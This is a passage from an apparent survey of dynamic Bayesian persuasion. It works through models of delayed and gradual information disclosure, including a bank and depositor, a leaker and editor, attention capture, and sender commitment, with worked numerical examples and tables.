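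The sharp contrast between the two cases depends on a shared prior. Suppose the receiver thinks the first state has probability 0.8 and the sender thinks 0.5, and each knows what the other thinks. The receiver then places a high value on a promise to reveal the first state if it is true, while the sender doubts that it will have to keep the promise. *Getting the Agent to Wait* calls the policy "catering to the bias". Even an impatient sender no longer reveals everything at one date. After a period of silence, it reveals the receiver's favoured state with some probability, then keeps revealing it gradually, and fully discloses the state only at the end. With enough disagreement, the initial silence disappears. A patient sender may never reveal the other state.

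The paper links its two main policies to web design. It explains pages that make readers scroll past advertisements to the very end as the work of impatient publishers, and pages that put some of the important content at the top as the work of patient ones. It doesn't measure anyone's discount rate, so these examples illustrate the theory but don't test it.

### Bad projects and the postdoc

The best policy for Liu's head of laboratory also depends on how her discount rate compares with the postdoc's, but if she is the more patient one, she should send a one-shot signal instead of releasing news slowly.

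To put numbers on the model, suppose that completing a good project is worth 1 to the postdoc, after subtracting his effort, and completing a bad one is worth −1. Both kinds finish at a rate of 5% a month, so the passage of time says nothing about quality, and the postdoc discounts at 5% a month. Without any promise he starts work at a belief of at least ½. If the head promises to reveal the project's quality at date $t$, he can abandon a bad project then, and he starts if

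$$\mu \;\ge\; (1-\mu)\left(1-e^{-0.1t}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is his belief that the project is good. The exponent is the sum of his discount rate and the completion rate. For a promise of the truth after one month, the promise threshold is 0.09. After a year it is 0.41, and it approaches ½ as the date recedes.

If the prior is 0.3, the one-shot signal leads the postdoc to complete every good project and three sevenths of the bad ones, and he never starts the rest. Under the longest delay he will accept, he works on everything for 5.6 months and then drops the bad projects. He completes all the good projects under both plans, so the head can compare the plans by what she gets from the bad ones. The table gives this as a share of what she would get if he completed every bad project.

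| Head's monthly discount rate | One-shot signal | Truth after 5.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With the delay, the head gets more work from the postdoc on bad projects now and less later, which benefits her only if she discounts the future more than the postdoc does. If their discount rates are equal, the two plans are equally good for her, just as the one-shot investigation and the delayed truth both gave the prosecutor 60% custody.

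Liu treats each plan as a lottery over the date when the postdoc abandons a bad project, and proves that no other plan does better in either case. Because of discounting, an extra month of work matters less the later it comes. This makes the head averse to risk in the date, while the postdoc, who is worse off the longer he works on a bad project, likes that risk. The player with the higher discount rate has the stronger risk preference. If that is the head, the best lottery is a single fixed date. If it is the postdoc, the best lottery is the riskiest one available, in which he either never starts or never stops. The one-shot signal produces this lottery.

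The patient sender in *Getting the Agent to Wait* can't go to this extreme, because a receiver who knew the truth was very far off would leave. But the postdoc can profit from the project without ever learning its quality, so once the signal has raised his belief to ½, he is willing to carry on until the project is finished.

Economists commonly assume that the sender is more patient than the receiver, in which case delay has no value in this setting. Liu notes that the receiver can be the more patient one, for example when the head is facing a promotion review and the postdoc has only just arrived. The same criterion applies if there are more than two levels of project quality.

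### When silence is bad news

Liu's second reason for disclosing over time is that when good projects tend to finish sooner, the postdoc grows pessimistic and eventually quits. This reason applies no matter how patient the head is.

Suppose that good projects finish at a rate of 10% a month and bad ones at 5%, and that the postdoc is willing to work as long as he puts the probability that his project is good at ½ or more. He starts at 2/3. With no news from the head, his odds that the project is good fall from 2:1 to 1:1 in 13.9 months, and he quits.

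The head needs to say nothing before then, because he works anyway. What she does next depends on her patience:

- If she is at least as patient as he is, she begins to reveal bad projects at a random rate of 5% a month. A bad project now ends the silence at a total rate of 10% a month, half through completion and half through her message. A good one ends it at the same rate through completion alone. Continued silence therefore tells him nothing, and his belief stays at ½ for as long as he works.
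- If she is less patient, she again prefers a fixed date. With a discount rate of 5% for the postdoc, and equal and opposite gains from a moment's work on good and bad projects, he will wait another 11 months. She reveals everything after about 24.8 months.

If his prior is below ½, a patient head first uses a one-shot signal to raise it to ½ and then starts the random disclosures, while an impatient head skips the signal and promises the truth at an earlier date.

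Both plans beat the best one-shot signal, since neither lets him give up on a good project that is taking a long time.

### A fresh state every period

In the models so far, the state is fixed, so a sender who has revealed it has nothing left to offer. In *Learning to Design Information*, a new state is drawn independently each period, so the sender always has new information to offer. The sender doesn't discount, while the receiver has a discount factor of $\gamma$. The paper mainly studies a sender who has to learn the receiver's prior, but it first solves the case in which the sender knows the prior.

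The paper's example has three states, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three actions. The receiver gets a payoff of 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 1 from the first action, ½ from the second and 0 from the third, regardless of the state. With no information, the receiver always takes the third action and has an expected payoff of 0.5.

The one-shot signal recommends the right action in the first two states. In the third state, it recommends the first action 40% of the time and the second action otherwise. The sender's payoff is 0.7 and the receiver's is 0.5.

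With two periods and $\gamma=1$, the sender can do better by exploiting the receiver first and compensating it afterwards:

| | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First period: always recommend the first action | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second period: mostly truthful recommendations | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.5 |

In the second period, the sender again recommends the first action in 40% of the cases where the third state occurs, and otherwise recommends the right action. Compared with acting alone, the receiver loses 0.3 in the first period and gains 0.3 in the second. If the receiver disobeys in the first period, the sender tells it nothing in the second, so the receiver is just willing to comply.

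As the receiver becomes fully patient and the number of periods grows, the sender's average payoff approaches the most the sender could earn if the receiver had to accept or refuse all recommendations in advance. This limit is 0.85 in the example.

The sender has to give up more in the trade when the receiver is impatient. Over 20 periods with $\gamma=0.7$, the best plan gives the sender an average payoff of about 0.728. Both players' payoffs oscillate because the sender alternates between briefly exploiting the receiver and compensating them.

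The sender can't leave all the compensation until the end, because a receiver that discounts the future needs more compensation the longer it waits. To make up for a loss of 0.3 today, the receiver needs about 0.43 next period or 0.61 in the period after that. Full disclosure adds only 0.5 to the receiver's payoff in a single period, so after two periods the sender can no longer make up the loss all at once. The sender therefore compensates the receiver promptly and starts again, which it can do because each new state gives it new information to offer. If $\gamma$ is below about 0.5, the sender stops making this trade and repeats the one-shot signal.

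The sender never loses from facing a more patient receiver. Let $s_t$ be what the receiver gains in period $t$ compared with acting on no information, which is negative when the sender is exploiting it. The value of continuing to obey from period $t$ onward, over and above what silence would give, is

$$G_t=s_t+\gamma\,G_{t+1}.$$

Under an optimal plan $G_t$ is never negative, since the receiver would otherwise do better to ignore the sender. If $\gamma$ rises and the plan stays the same, $G_t$ doesn't change in the last period. Working backward from there, the receiver gives more weight in each earlier period to a future value that is zero or positive, so $G_t$ can't fall. The receiver's immediate gain from disobeying doesn't depend on $\gamma$, but it now has at least as much to lose, so it still complies with the old plan. The sender can therefore get the same payoff as before, and a new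 plan may give it more. The receiver's own average payoff can rise or fall as $\gamma$ rises.

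## Disclosure when the state itself changes

Once the firm in the three-action example knows the state, the consultant has no more information to offer. If the state keeps changing, though, the sender can always withhold information about future states. In the extreme case, a new state is drawn every period. Tang and Subramanian (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games*, give a two-period example in which the sender reveals everything in the first period and the receiver still takes the action the sender prefers. The receiver gives up a payoff of 499 so that the sender can gain 0.01, because the sender threatens to say nothing in the second period, when acting without information would lower the receiver's payoff by about 500.

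Most states change more slowly than that. Information about today's state is still partly useful tomorrow, so a sender who reveals it loses only some leverage. This case has been solved for a patient receiver in two models, one where the state changes at most once and one where it keeps changing forever.

### A single jump

*Dynamic Information Design* (Farhadi and Teneketzis, 2021) studies a state that may turn from good to bad and then stays bad. In one application, a bank (the sender) wants to stop a depositor (the receiver) from withdrawing her savings. She wants to withdraw as soon as the bank becomes unsound and not before, and she learns about its condition only from its reports.

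The bank is sound in period 1 with probability $\mu$, and in each later period a sound bank becomes unsound with probability $q$. Let $\theta$ be the first period in which the bank is unsound and $\tau$ the period in which the depositor withdraws. She loses 1 from a false alarm ($\tau<\theta$). Otherwise she loses $c$ for each period of delay, for a total of $c(\tau-\theta)$. The bank's payoff is $\tau-1$, the number of periods for which it keeps her money. Neither side discounts, the game has a fixed last period, and the bank commits to its whole plan at the start.

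While the bank is sound, both sides want her to leave her money where it is. They disagree only after a jump, so the bank just has to decide how long to hide one. Farhadi and Teneketzis prove that it can do no better than the following plan:

- Before some period $n$, it says nothing.
- In period $n$, if it is unsound, it says nothing with probability $h$ and admits the truth otherwise.
- After period $n$, it reports a jump immediately.

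The depositor goes along with this if, in every period $t$ up to $n$,

$$c\left[\sum_{l=t}^{n-1}\Pr(\theta\le l)+h\Pr(\theta\le n)\right]\le \Pr(\theta>t).$$

The left side is the loss she expects from getting the news late if she waits, and the right side is the risk of a false alarm if she withdraws now.

### Finding the date

Suppose the bank is certainly sound in period 1, $q$ is 1/2, $c$ is 1/4 and the last period is far off. If the bank never reported anything, the depositor's expected loss would be 1/2 from withdrawing in period 2, 3/8 in period 3 and 7/16 in period 4, so she would withdraw in period 3.

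To find the best plan, the algorithm tries $n=1$, $n=2$ and so on, and computes the largest $h$ that satisfies all the inequalities for each. If $h$ is at least 1, she would tolerate a plan that always hides a jump in that period, so the algorithm moves on to the next. It stops at the first $n$ for which $h$ is below 1. A theorem in Farhadi and Teneketzis's 2020 version of *Dynamic Information Design* shortens the search. The hardest period to get her through is the one in which she would have withdrawn if she had received no reports, so once $n$ reaches that period, only its inequality matters.

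In the example that is period 3, when the chance that the bank is still sound is ¼. Withdrawing would therefore cost her ¼ on average. Since delay costs ¼ a period, she will accept an expected delay of exactly one period from then on. The bank is unsound in period 3 with probability 3/4, so staying silent uses up 3/4 of a period and leaves ¼. In period 4 it is unsound with probability 7/8, so it can hide this with probability

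$$h=\frac{1/4}{7/8}=\frac27 .$$

The depositor's decision rule is a threshold on her belief that the bank is sound, and the threshold moves:

| Period | Her belief after hearing nothing | Lowest belief at which she waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 5 onward | 1 | 1/5 |

If she expected no reports, the threshold would stay at 1/3 until the final period. Here it falls because she is getting closer to learning the truth, and by period 3 it is just low enough to keep her. In period 4 silence is good news for the first time, since the bank could have reported a jump. Farhadi and Teneketzis stress that her threshold changes over time, unlike that of Ely's worker, who checks her email at the same belief whatever the date. A patient receiver whose sender changes its reporting over time would not use a fixed threshold.

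### What the plan earns

The bank keeps the deposit for 3.5 periods on average. It would keep the deposit for 2 periods if it never reported anything, and for an average of 2 if it always told the truth.

No plan can give the bank more than 3.5. The bank's payoff is at most the average number of sound periods, which is 2, plus the average delay after a jump, and withdrawing too early only lowers it. The depositor can hold her expected cost to 3/8 by ignoring the bank, so no plan can cost her more than that. Each period of delay costs her ¼, so the average delay is at most 1.5 periods. The best plan reaches this limit and leaves her no rent, just as the product manager's promise left the executive none.

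The same calculation implies that the best plan need not be unique. If the game had no last period, the bank could report every jump either one or two periods late, with equal probability. The average delay would again be 1.5 periods, and the depositor would again be willing to wait, though barely willing from period 3 onward. Without discounting, the bank does not care whether the delay comes early or late.

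That second plan looks much like Ely's delayed beep. Ball reports that Ely found, in a 2015 working paper, that the beep is still optimal for a forward-looking worker, and attributes this to the worker having only two actions. Zhao and colleagues give a different account, crediting the same paper only with reformulating the problem. The bank example is at least consistent with Ball's account.

The 2020 version also compares the best plan with simpler ones when the bank is sound at first with probability 0.9, $q$ is 0.3 and there are 50 periods. Its formulas give these average numbers of periods before a withdrawal:

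| Cost of delay per period | No reports | Full information | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 5 | 3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.7 |

The advantage over the best simpler plan is largest, at 60.5%, when the penalty for delay is 0.06. It drops to 5.4% when the penalty for a period of delay equals the penalty for a false alarm. In that case, the best simpler plan is to hide a jump with the same probability in every period.

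With $q$ fixed at 0.1, the promise delays the start of disclosure past the depositor's own withdrawal date by at least one period in about 70% of the combinations of starting belief and delay cost, and by at least four periods in 31%. In the roughly 30% with no such delay, she doubts the bank so much at the outset that she won't wait even one period for the truth.

The finite horizon only limits how large $n$ can be. The 2021 version extends the results to an infinite horizon, to jump probabilities that vary over time, and to more than two states, provided that one of them is permanent.

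### A state that never settles

Once the depositor knows that the bank is unsound, the bank has nothing more to withhold, whereas Ball's sender always has more to withhold. In one of the paper's examples, the sender is a leaker who passes protected information to a media outlet in return for slanted coverage. We can treat the outlet's editor as the receiver.

The state $\theta_t$ is now a number that moves at random in continuous time, and the editor chooses a number $a_t$ at every moment. His loss is $(a_t-\theta_t)^2$, because he wants coverage that fits the facts. The leaker's loss is $(a_t-\theta_t-\beta)^2$, because she wants the coverage shifted by $\beta$ in her favour. Both discount at rate $r$.

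The editor can comply to any degree, so there is no belief at which he switches from refusing to complying. The slant $b$ is the gap between his action and his best guess of the state, and the variance $v$ measures how uncertain that guess is. On average he loses $b^2+v$ and the leaker loses $(b-\beta)^2+v$, so they disagree about the slant but both want the variance to be low. A limit on the slant replaces the belief threshold, and this limit depends on how much the editor still stands to learn.

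Ball's two-period example shows the limit most simply. The second state equals $\rho$ times the first plus a random change with variance $\sigma^2$. An editor who obeys in the first period learns the state in the second, and one who disobeys learns nothing. With a discount factor of $\delta$, he accepts a first-period slant of $b_1$ if

$$b_1^2\le\delta\,(\rho^2v_1+\sigma^2).$$

The right side is the discounted uncertainty he would face in the second period without the leaker's help. Part of it, $\rho^2v_1$, comes from what she didn't tell him in the first period. The other part, $\sigma^2$, is new, so nothing she revealed earlier could have removed it.

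When $\delta$, $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are 1 and $\beta$ is 3, a leaker who reveals the first state completely gets a slant of 1 and a first-period loss of $(1-3)^2=4$. If she withholds enough information to leave a variance of 1.25, the slant rises to 1.5 and her loss falls to $2.25+1.25=3.5$. Withholding more would increase her loss, because the reduced accuracy would outweigh the gain in slant.

### Why the delay shrinks

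In continuous time she makes this trade at every moment. The simplest case is a pure random walk, in which the variance rises by $\sigma^2$ per unit of time if the editor hears nothing. Reducing his variance by 1 for good saves him 1 per unit of time forever, which is worth $1/r$. To make up for a slant that costs him $b^2$ per unit of time, the leaker's reports must therefore remove variance at the rate $rb^2$:

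$$r\,b(t)^2=\sigma^2-v'(t).$$

The right side is the increase that would have happened without reports, minus the change that does happen. If the variance reaches zero at date $T$, adding up the changes from any earlier date $s$ gives

$$v(s)=\int_s^T\left(r\,b(u)^2-\sigma^2\right)du .$$

The editor must be uncertain enough at $s$ to leave room for all the later rewards. So a larger slant at date $t$ requires him to be less well informed at every date before $t$, which hurts the leaker too. Raising $b(t)^2$ by one unit adds $r$ to the variance at all those earlier dates, and the discounted cost to her is $r\int_0^t e^{-rs}ds=1-e^{-rt}$. Setting this against what she gains from more slant at $t$ gives

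$$e^{-rt}(\beta-b)=(1-e^{-rt})\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b(t)=\beta e^{-rt}.$$

At the start there are no earlier dates, so she can ask for the full $\beta$ without any downside. The slant then shrinks as its downside grows, and the variance she has to maintain shrinks too.

How should she produce this variance? Ball proves that she can achieve any path consistent with Bayes' rule by reporting, at each moment, exactly what the state was at some earlier moment. In a random walk, a report of age $d$ leaves a variance of $\sigma^2d$, so a falling variance means a shrinking delay. (Noisy reports of the current state would do equally well if they produced the same variance, because only $b$ and $v$ enter the payoffs.)

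Suppose both players discount at 10% a month, the state's variance grows by 0.1 a month and $\beta$ is 3. If the editor is uncertain enough to begin with, the best plan looks like this:

| Month | Slant | Editor's variance | Age of the state in the leaker's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.90 | a blurred report of the starting state |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.17 | a less blurred report of the starting state |
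| 6 | 1.6 | 0.36 | 3.6 months |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 1.1 months |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 3 days |
| 11 onward | 1.0 | 0 | current |

Exact reports begin after about five months. An editor whose variance starts above 2.90 immediately gets enough information to lower it to 2.90. If his variance starts at 1.17, the leaker begins with the plan for month 3 and never obtains more than 2.2.

### Leverage over an informed receiver

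From month 11 the editor knows the current state at every moment, but he keeps slanting his coverage by 1. If he stopped, the leaker would go silent and the variance of his belief would rise from zero by 0.1 a month. His discounted average loss would then be $\sigma^2/r=1$ per unit of time, the same as his loss from the slant. The largest slant the leaker can get from a fully informed editor is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt r$.

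If $\beta$ is no larger than this, the leaker reports the current state from the beginning and still gets all the slant she wants. In the example, this would happen if the variance grew by 0.9 a month or more. A more volatile state thus makes the sender more open, because the threat about the future gives her the leverage she would otherwise get by withholding information.

If the state never changed, the threat would weaken as the editor learned. Ball shows that the slant and the variance would both shrink towards zero without reaching it. The editor loses almost nothing from a tiny slant, so will accept one in return for almost no information, whereas the consultant's firm always gives up something substantial by running the pilot.

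### Patience and persistence

Discounting affects the delay in two opposing ways. A less patient editor wants more information for each unit of slant, so the leaker has to hold back more at first. But she also cuts the slant faster, because each unit now requires more information. Doubling both players' discount rate to 20% a month raises the starting variance from 2.9 to 3.5, yet by month 6 the report is only 11 days old instead of 3.6 months. Reports become current after a little over seven months, and the final slant is 0.71.

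The parameter $\kappa$ describes the state's persistence. It is zero for the random walk, negative if the state tends to return to its average and positive if it tends to move away from it. When $\kappa$ is negative, removing variance now improves the editor's later guesses less, so he demands that more be removed. The term $r-2\kappa$ replaces $r$, and the final slant becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{r-2\kappa}$. If the state returned towards its average at 5% a month, the final slant in the example would again be 0.71 instead of 1. As with discounting, Ball finds that the slant always falls when $r-2\kappa$ rises, but the editor's uncertainty can rise or fall.

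The amount of slant the leaker obtains per unit of withheld information also determines what she reveals first when she knows about several unrelated matters. This amount is largest for the most persistent matter, so she does best to keep the editor waiting longest on that one. Reports on the others become current sooner, starting with the least persistent.

### Why the bank and the leaker act differently

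The bank starts with complete silence, while the leaker is willing to pass on old news. The bank benefits directly from hiding a jump, because it keeps the depositor's money in every period she fails to learn of it. The leaker gains nothing from the editor's ignorance itself. An editor who knows less still publishes his best guess, which is less accurate but no more slanted, so both of them lose. The leaker keeps him uninformed only so that she has information to reward him with later. Ball therefore attributes the gradual disclosure to the sender's own interest in accurate actions.

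Whether quitting is final also matters. The depositor's withdrawal and the executive's launch are both final, so only the leaker needs to threaten silence.

Finally, the bank's influence ends with the jump. After period $n$ it cannot get the depositor to delay any further, and it keeps her money only while it stays sound. A bank that could recover would always have more news to offer. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (2026) studies such a case, a firm whose condition keeps switching between favourable and unfavourable. The sender reports only the truth but commits in advance to how quickly it reveals each condition. The receiver follows the reports only if doing so gives it a long-run average payoff at least as high as acting on its prior information would.

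## What happens when the sender cannot commit

The depositor leaves her money in the bank because the bank has promised to report trouble. But when trouble comes, she has already waited, and the bank would gain by keeping quiet a little longer. Many of the plans described so far have this weakness. The sender promises information as a reward for the receiver's compliance, but has little reason to provide it once the receiver has complied. A receiver who expects this may not comply.

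### The next signal, or no signal at all

How much the sender loses depends on how far ahead it can bind itself. With one-period commitment, a drug company must publish the result of its next trial but need not run another. A company that can report whatever it likes has no commitment, and economists call its reports cheap talk.

A sender who is free to choose between two messages will always send the one with the higher payoff, so cheap talk can carry information only if the messages give the sender equal payoffs. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) shows that the most a sender can get in one meeting is the height, at the prior, of the quasi-concave envelope, which is the lowest curve on or above the payoff graph that never falls and then rises again. The gap between this curve and the concave envelope is the value of commitment. The prosecutor's payoff graph is a single upward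 step, so it is its own quasi-concave envelope. At a prior of 0.3, cheap talk therefore gives him nothing, and the value of commitment is the full 0.6 that he gets with it.

Repeated meetings can restore some of the benefit of commitment. A judge who hears many cases from one prosecutor can compare how often the prosecutor reports guilt with how often an honest investigation would. The paper shows that this monitoring can sustain whatever a sender with partial commitment could earn in a single meeting.

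*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run more in private and disclose only the results it likes. No equilibrium gives the sender its full commitment payoff if it would gain from this extra experimentation and selective disclosure after its best experiment, and the receiver is unsure enough about how many more experiments it can run. If either condition fails, some equilibria may give the sender that payoff.

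Most work on dynamic persuasion sets these problems aside and lets the sender commit to one signal at a time. The timing of that commitment still matters. In Orlov and colleagues' two-period example, the sender can't commit to the second signal until the receiver has made her first choice, and the promise of later information fails completely. In the results that follow, the sender commits to the next signal before the receiver decides whether to wait for it.

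### Paying early

*Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) studies a sender who wants only to keep the receiver's attention. Suppose a review site earns money for every minute a visitor stays, and the visitor is choosing between two phones. The better phone is worth 1 to him and the other is worth 0. He thinks the first phone is better with probability 0.7, and each minute on the site lowers his payoff by 0.05. The site can keep him for six minutes by promising to reveal the better phone at the end, since $1-6\times0.05=0.7$ is his expected payoff from choosing at once.

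After three silent minutes, the site no longer wants to keep its promise to reveal the truth at minute six. The visitor can't get those three minutes back, and choosing now is still worth 0.7 to him, so he would again wait up to six minutes for the truth. The site would therefore rather make him wait another six minutes than the three that remain.

It can avoid this temptation by telling him a little each minute:

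| Minute | Possible beliefs that the first phone is better | Value of choosing now | Longest he would wait for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 minutes |

The visitor still stays for six minutes and still leaves knowing the truth, so the site loses nothing by giving him news early. But now the site can't hold him for longer than it originally planned, because he already has most of what he came for and would leave. The site's promise is credible because it can't take information back, which was a handicap for the consultant, who had less left to offer after each disclosure. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that money doesn't work this way, because a sender can later take back whatever it pays.

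This approach works because partial news can raise the expected value of $m$ but never changes that of $M$. It therefore improves the receiver's alternative to waiting without changing the expected value of what the receiver is waiting for.

### A general result

Koh and colleagues extend this to any problem in which the receiver makes one irreversible choice, whatever the two players' preferences. A sender with long-term commitment only needs to say "carry on" until the receiver should stop. But many different messages before then can usually produce the same joint distribution of stopping times and beliefs. Saying only "carry on" makes it as easy as possible to keep the receiver waiting, which also tempts the sender to ask for a longer wait.

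A plan is dynamically consistent if, at every date and belief that can arise before the receiver stops, the sender cannot earn more by switching to another plan that the receiver would accept. This is stricter than renegotiation-proofness, which rules out only changes that benefit both players.

A plan passes the test if the receiver is only just willing to wait at every date. The receiver would then accept a later change only if it left the receiver no worse off. If such a change also helped the sender, the sender could have included it in the original plan, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

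If "carry on" leaves the receiver strictly willing to wait at some dates, the sender can repair the plan by working backwards from the last date at which it discloses anything. At the date before, it spreads out the receiver's beliefs until waiting for that disclosure is worth no more than stopping, and it then repeats this for each earlier date. Koh and colleagues prove that with a finite number of dates this always produces a dynamically consistent plan with the same outcome. In continuous time, they prove that the sender can come as close to consistency as it likes, but whether it can achieve full consistency is an open question.

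### Inching the goalposts

The earlier example of Ely and Szydlowski's worker shows why the interim messages matter. An easy task takes 4 months, a hard one takes 12, and the reward is worth 10 months of effort. After the sender's first message, the worker thinks his task is easy with probability 0.25 and is just willing to start. The sender has promised to tell him by month 4 whether the task is easy or hard.

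If she says nothing, his position improves as he works because less remains to be done. By month two, continuing under her plan is worth 2 months of effort to him, while his best option without her is worth 0.5. She can exploit this difference by withholding the truth until month ten. He would still keep working, and if the task is easy, he would work for six months after finishing it. But with this delay he works 11.5 months on average for a reward worth 10 months of effort, so if he expects the delay, he never starts.

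Koh and colleagues call the silent plan "teleporting" the goalposts and propose "inching" them instead. The sender gradually reveals easy tasks, at a rate that keeps the worker just willing to go on. At month $t$, with no news so far, his expected gain from continuing is $t-2+8e$, where $e$ is his belief that the task is easy. Quitting is worth 0, so the sender needs

$$e=\frac{2-t}{8}.$$

| Month | Belief that the task is easy, if he has heard nothing | Share of easy tasks already revealed | Gain from continuing, with gradual news | Gain from continuing, with silence |
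|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 57% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 2 |

A worker who learns at month one that his task is easy works three more months and finishes it, as he would have done anyway. If he has heard nothing by month two, he knows the task is hard, but by then it is worth completing. The sender gets the same amount of work as under the silent plan, and she can never ask for more.

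An impatient receiver needs frequent news because acting alone becomes less attractive to him whenever communication pauses, and the sender can use that to renegotiate.

### A judge who can end the trial

The same method gives the path of beliefs when the receiver has two choices and the sender cares about both what the receiver chooses and when. Suppose the judge can end a trial whenever she likes, and each month of trial lowers her payoff by 0.05. A conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor, plus 0.08 for each month the trial has lasted, perhaps because of the publicity. An acquittal is worth 0.02 for each month.

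At a prior of 0.3, the prosecutor begins with his one-shot signal. If it raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5, he now goes on looking for an alibi. If he finds one, it saves the judge from a wrongful conviction, which is worth 1 to her, so she is just willing to continue if alibis turn up at a rate of 5% a month. As long as none does, her belief in guilt rises:

$$p(t)=0.5\,e^{0.05t}.$$

The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty reaches 0.64 after five months and 0.82 after ten, when the prosecutor closes his case and she convicts. She convicts only 36% of defendants, compared with 60% under the one-shot signal, but the longer trials raise the prosecutor's expected payoff from 0.60 to about 0.68. She is only just willing to keep listening throughout, so the prosecutor needs no long-term commitment.

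The more the prosecutor cares about the verdict itself, the sooner he stops. If a conviction were worth 1.3 before the bonus for delay, he would close his case after five months. At 1.6 or more, he would stop immediately, which brings back the one-shot policy.

Koh and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which the prosecutor gains more from delaying acquittals than from delaying convictions. He may then look for proof of guilt, such as a fingerprint. The judge's belief in guilt gradually falls until the prosecutor finds it or she acquits. Both results require that any preference the prosecutor has for uncertain verdict dates be no stronger than the judge's aversion to them.

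In the paper's last application, a firm is developing a product that users may adopt, and the product has many possible levels of quality. The firm wants to hold users' attention if the product is good but not if it is bad. Under the best plan, the firm reveals middling quality at once. It then reveals bad products gradually, the worst last, and good ones at fixed dates, the best last. Users still waiting become surer that the product is either very good or very bad. The paper compares this with the long promotional campaign for the video game *No Man's Sky*, although an anecdote can't show that the firm behind the game was following the theory.

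### When evidence takes time to produce

All of these senders could reveal the truth instantly. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) removes that ability. Its sender must build a case gradually, and the receiver can act at any time. Every moment that the sender produces evidence and the receiver listens lowers both their payoffs. The sender only wants the receiver to take a particular one of two actions, and has no wish for delay.

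The one-shot signal is now a poor pitch, because it gives the judge no benefit and she won't pay even a small cost to hear it. To be worth hearing, the prosecutor has to aim for a belief in guilt above 0.5:

| Belief at which she convicts | Share convicted | Judge's payoff before listening costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.00 |

If listening lowers the judge's payoff by 0.1 in total, for example, the prosecutor has to aim to raise her belief to at least 0.6. But she is willing to convict once her belief reaches 0.5, and he would like to stop there. If she expects him to, she decides the case without listening. When she is about to decide, he seeks the quickest possible conviction with the least informative evidence that could achieve it, and she isn't willing to wait for that evidence. Each player's behaviour is therefore a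 best response to the other's, and no persuasion takes place.

In other equilibria the judge expects him to continue. If he stops early she doesn't convict, because she thinks he will soon resume, so he gains nothing by stopping. Che and colleagues prove that as costs shrink towards zero, equilibria of this kind can approach every outcome in the table and everything in between, from the one-shot optimum to full disclosure. The equilibrium in which persuasion collapses also remains. The model is therefore of little use for predicting how much a sender without long-term commitment will reveal, since that depends on what the receiver expects.

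A small change in the rules can remove this ambiguity. Che and colleagues discuss Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval, in which the company can't pause its research without abandoning the drug, and the regulator can act only after the company applies for approval. The regulator can then hold out for more evidence, and the only equilibrium is the one it likes best. If the company could pause, a range of outcomes would again be possible.

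Che and colleagues also find three ways the prosecutor tries to persuade the judge. When she is close to convicting, he looks for alibis, and her belief in guilt rises as long as he finds none. When she is very doubtful, this would take too long, so he gambles on finding a rare piece of strong evidence of guilt, and her belief falls while he searches. In between, he may do both at once, in proportions that keep her belief steady until he finds something. The alibi search resembles the one in the longer trial above, except that the prosecutor there wanted the trial to last, while here he is only short of evidence.

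### What slowness costs by itself

Having to release information slowly hurts the sender even when commitment has no value. In Escudé and Sinander's *Slow Persuasion* (2023), the sender can inform the receiver only gradually, and the receiver, as Che and colleagues note, acts repeatedly and myopically. Such a receiver ignores promises, so the sender gains nothing from long-term commitment. The sender's value still falls below the concave envelope, because the receiver must pass through beliefs at which the sender earns less before reaching the beliefs the sender wants.

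The sender loses less the more patient he is, and he loses nothing if he is perfectly patient. Suppose the judge rules on custody continuously, her belief starts at 0.3, and the evidence moves it at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 over a month. The prosecutor keeps informing her until her belief reaches 0 or 0.5. He would earn 0.60 if it reached one of those values immediately. With a monthly discount rate of 1% he earns 0.57, with 5% he earns 0.47, and with 20% he earns 0.28.

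In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) let a sender blur, delay or batch a stream of evidence and decide when to stop. The sender can commit to the whole plan, and each further period of delay costs it at least as much as the one before. Their main result is that the sender should pass on all evidence as it arrives and persuade only by choosing when to stop. Open evidence can produce any distribution of final beliefs that filtering can, at no higher expected delay cost.

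Stopping early is a strong enough tool because certainty is expensive. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, their formula for the average duration gives these figures for the prosecutor:

| Belief in guilt at which he gives up | Share convicted | Average months of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 59% | 3.0 |

Proving innocence beyond all doubt would bring the share up to 60%, but it would take forever.

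The theorem requires that the receiver never learn faster than she would from the open evidence. Without this condition, the sender can do better by filtering the evidence than by disclosing it openly. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's counterexample, the sender waits until date one and then very quickly releases a single bit indicating whether the evidence so far favours the good state. A favourable bit combines strong cases with weak ones and persuades the receiver half the time, more often than the open evidence would by the same date. This helps a sender who faces something close to a deadline.

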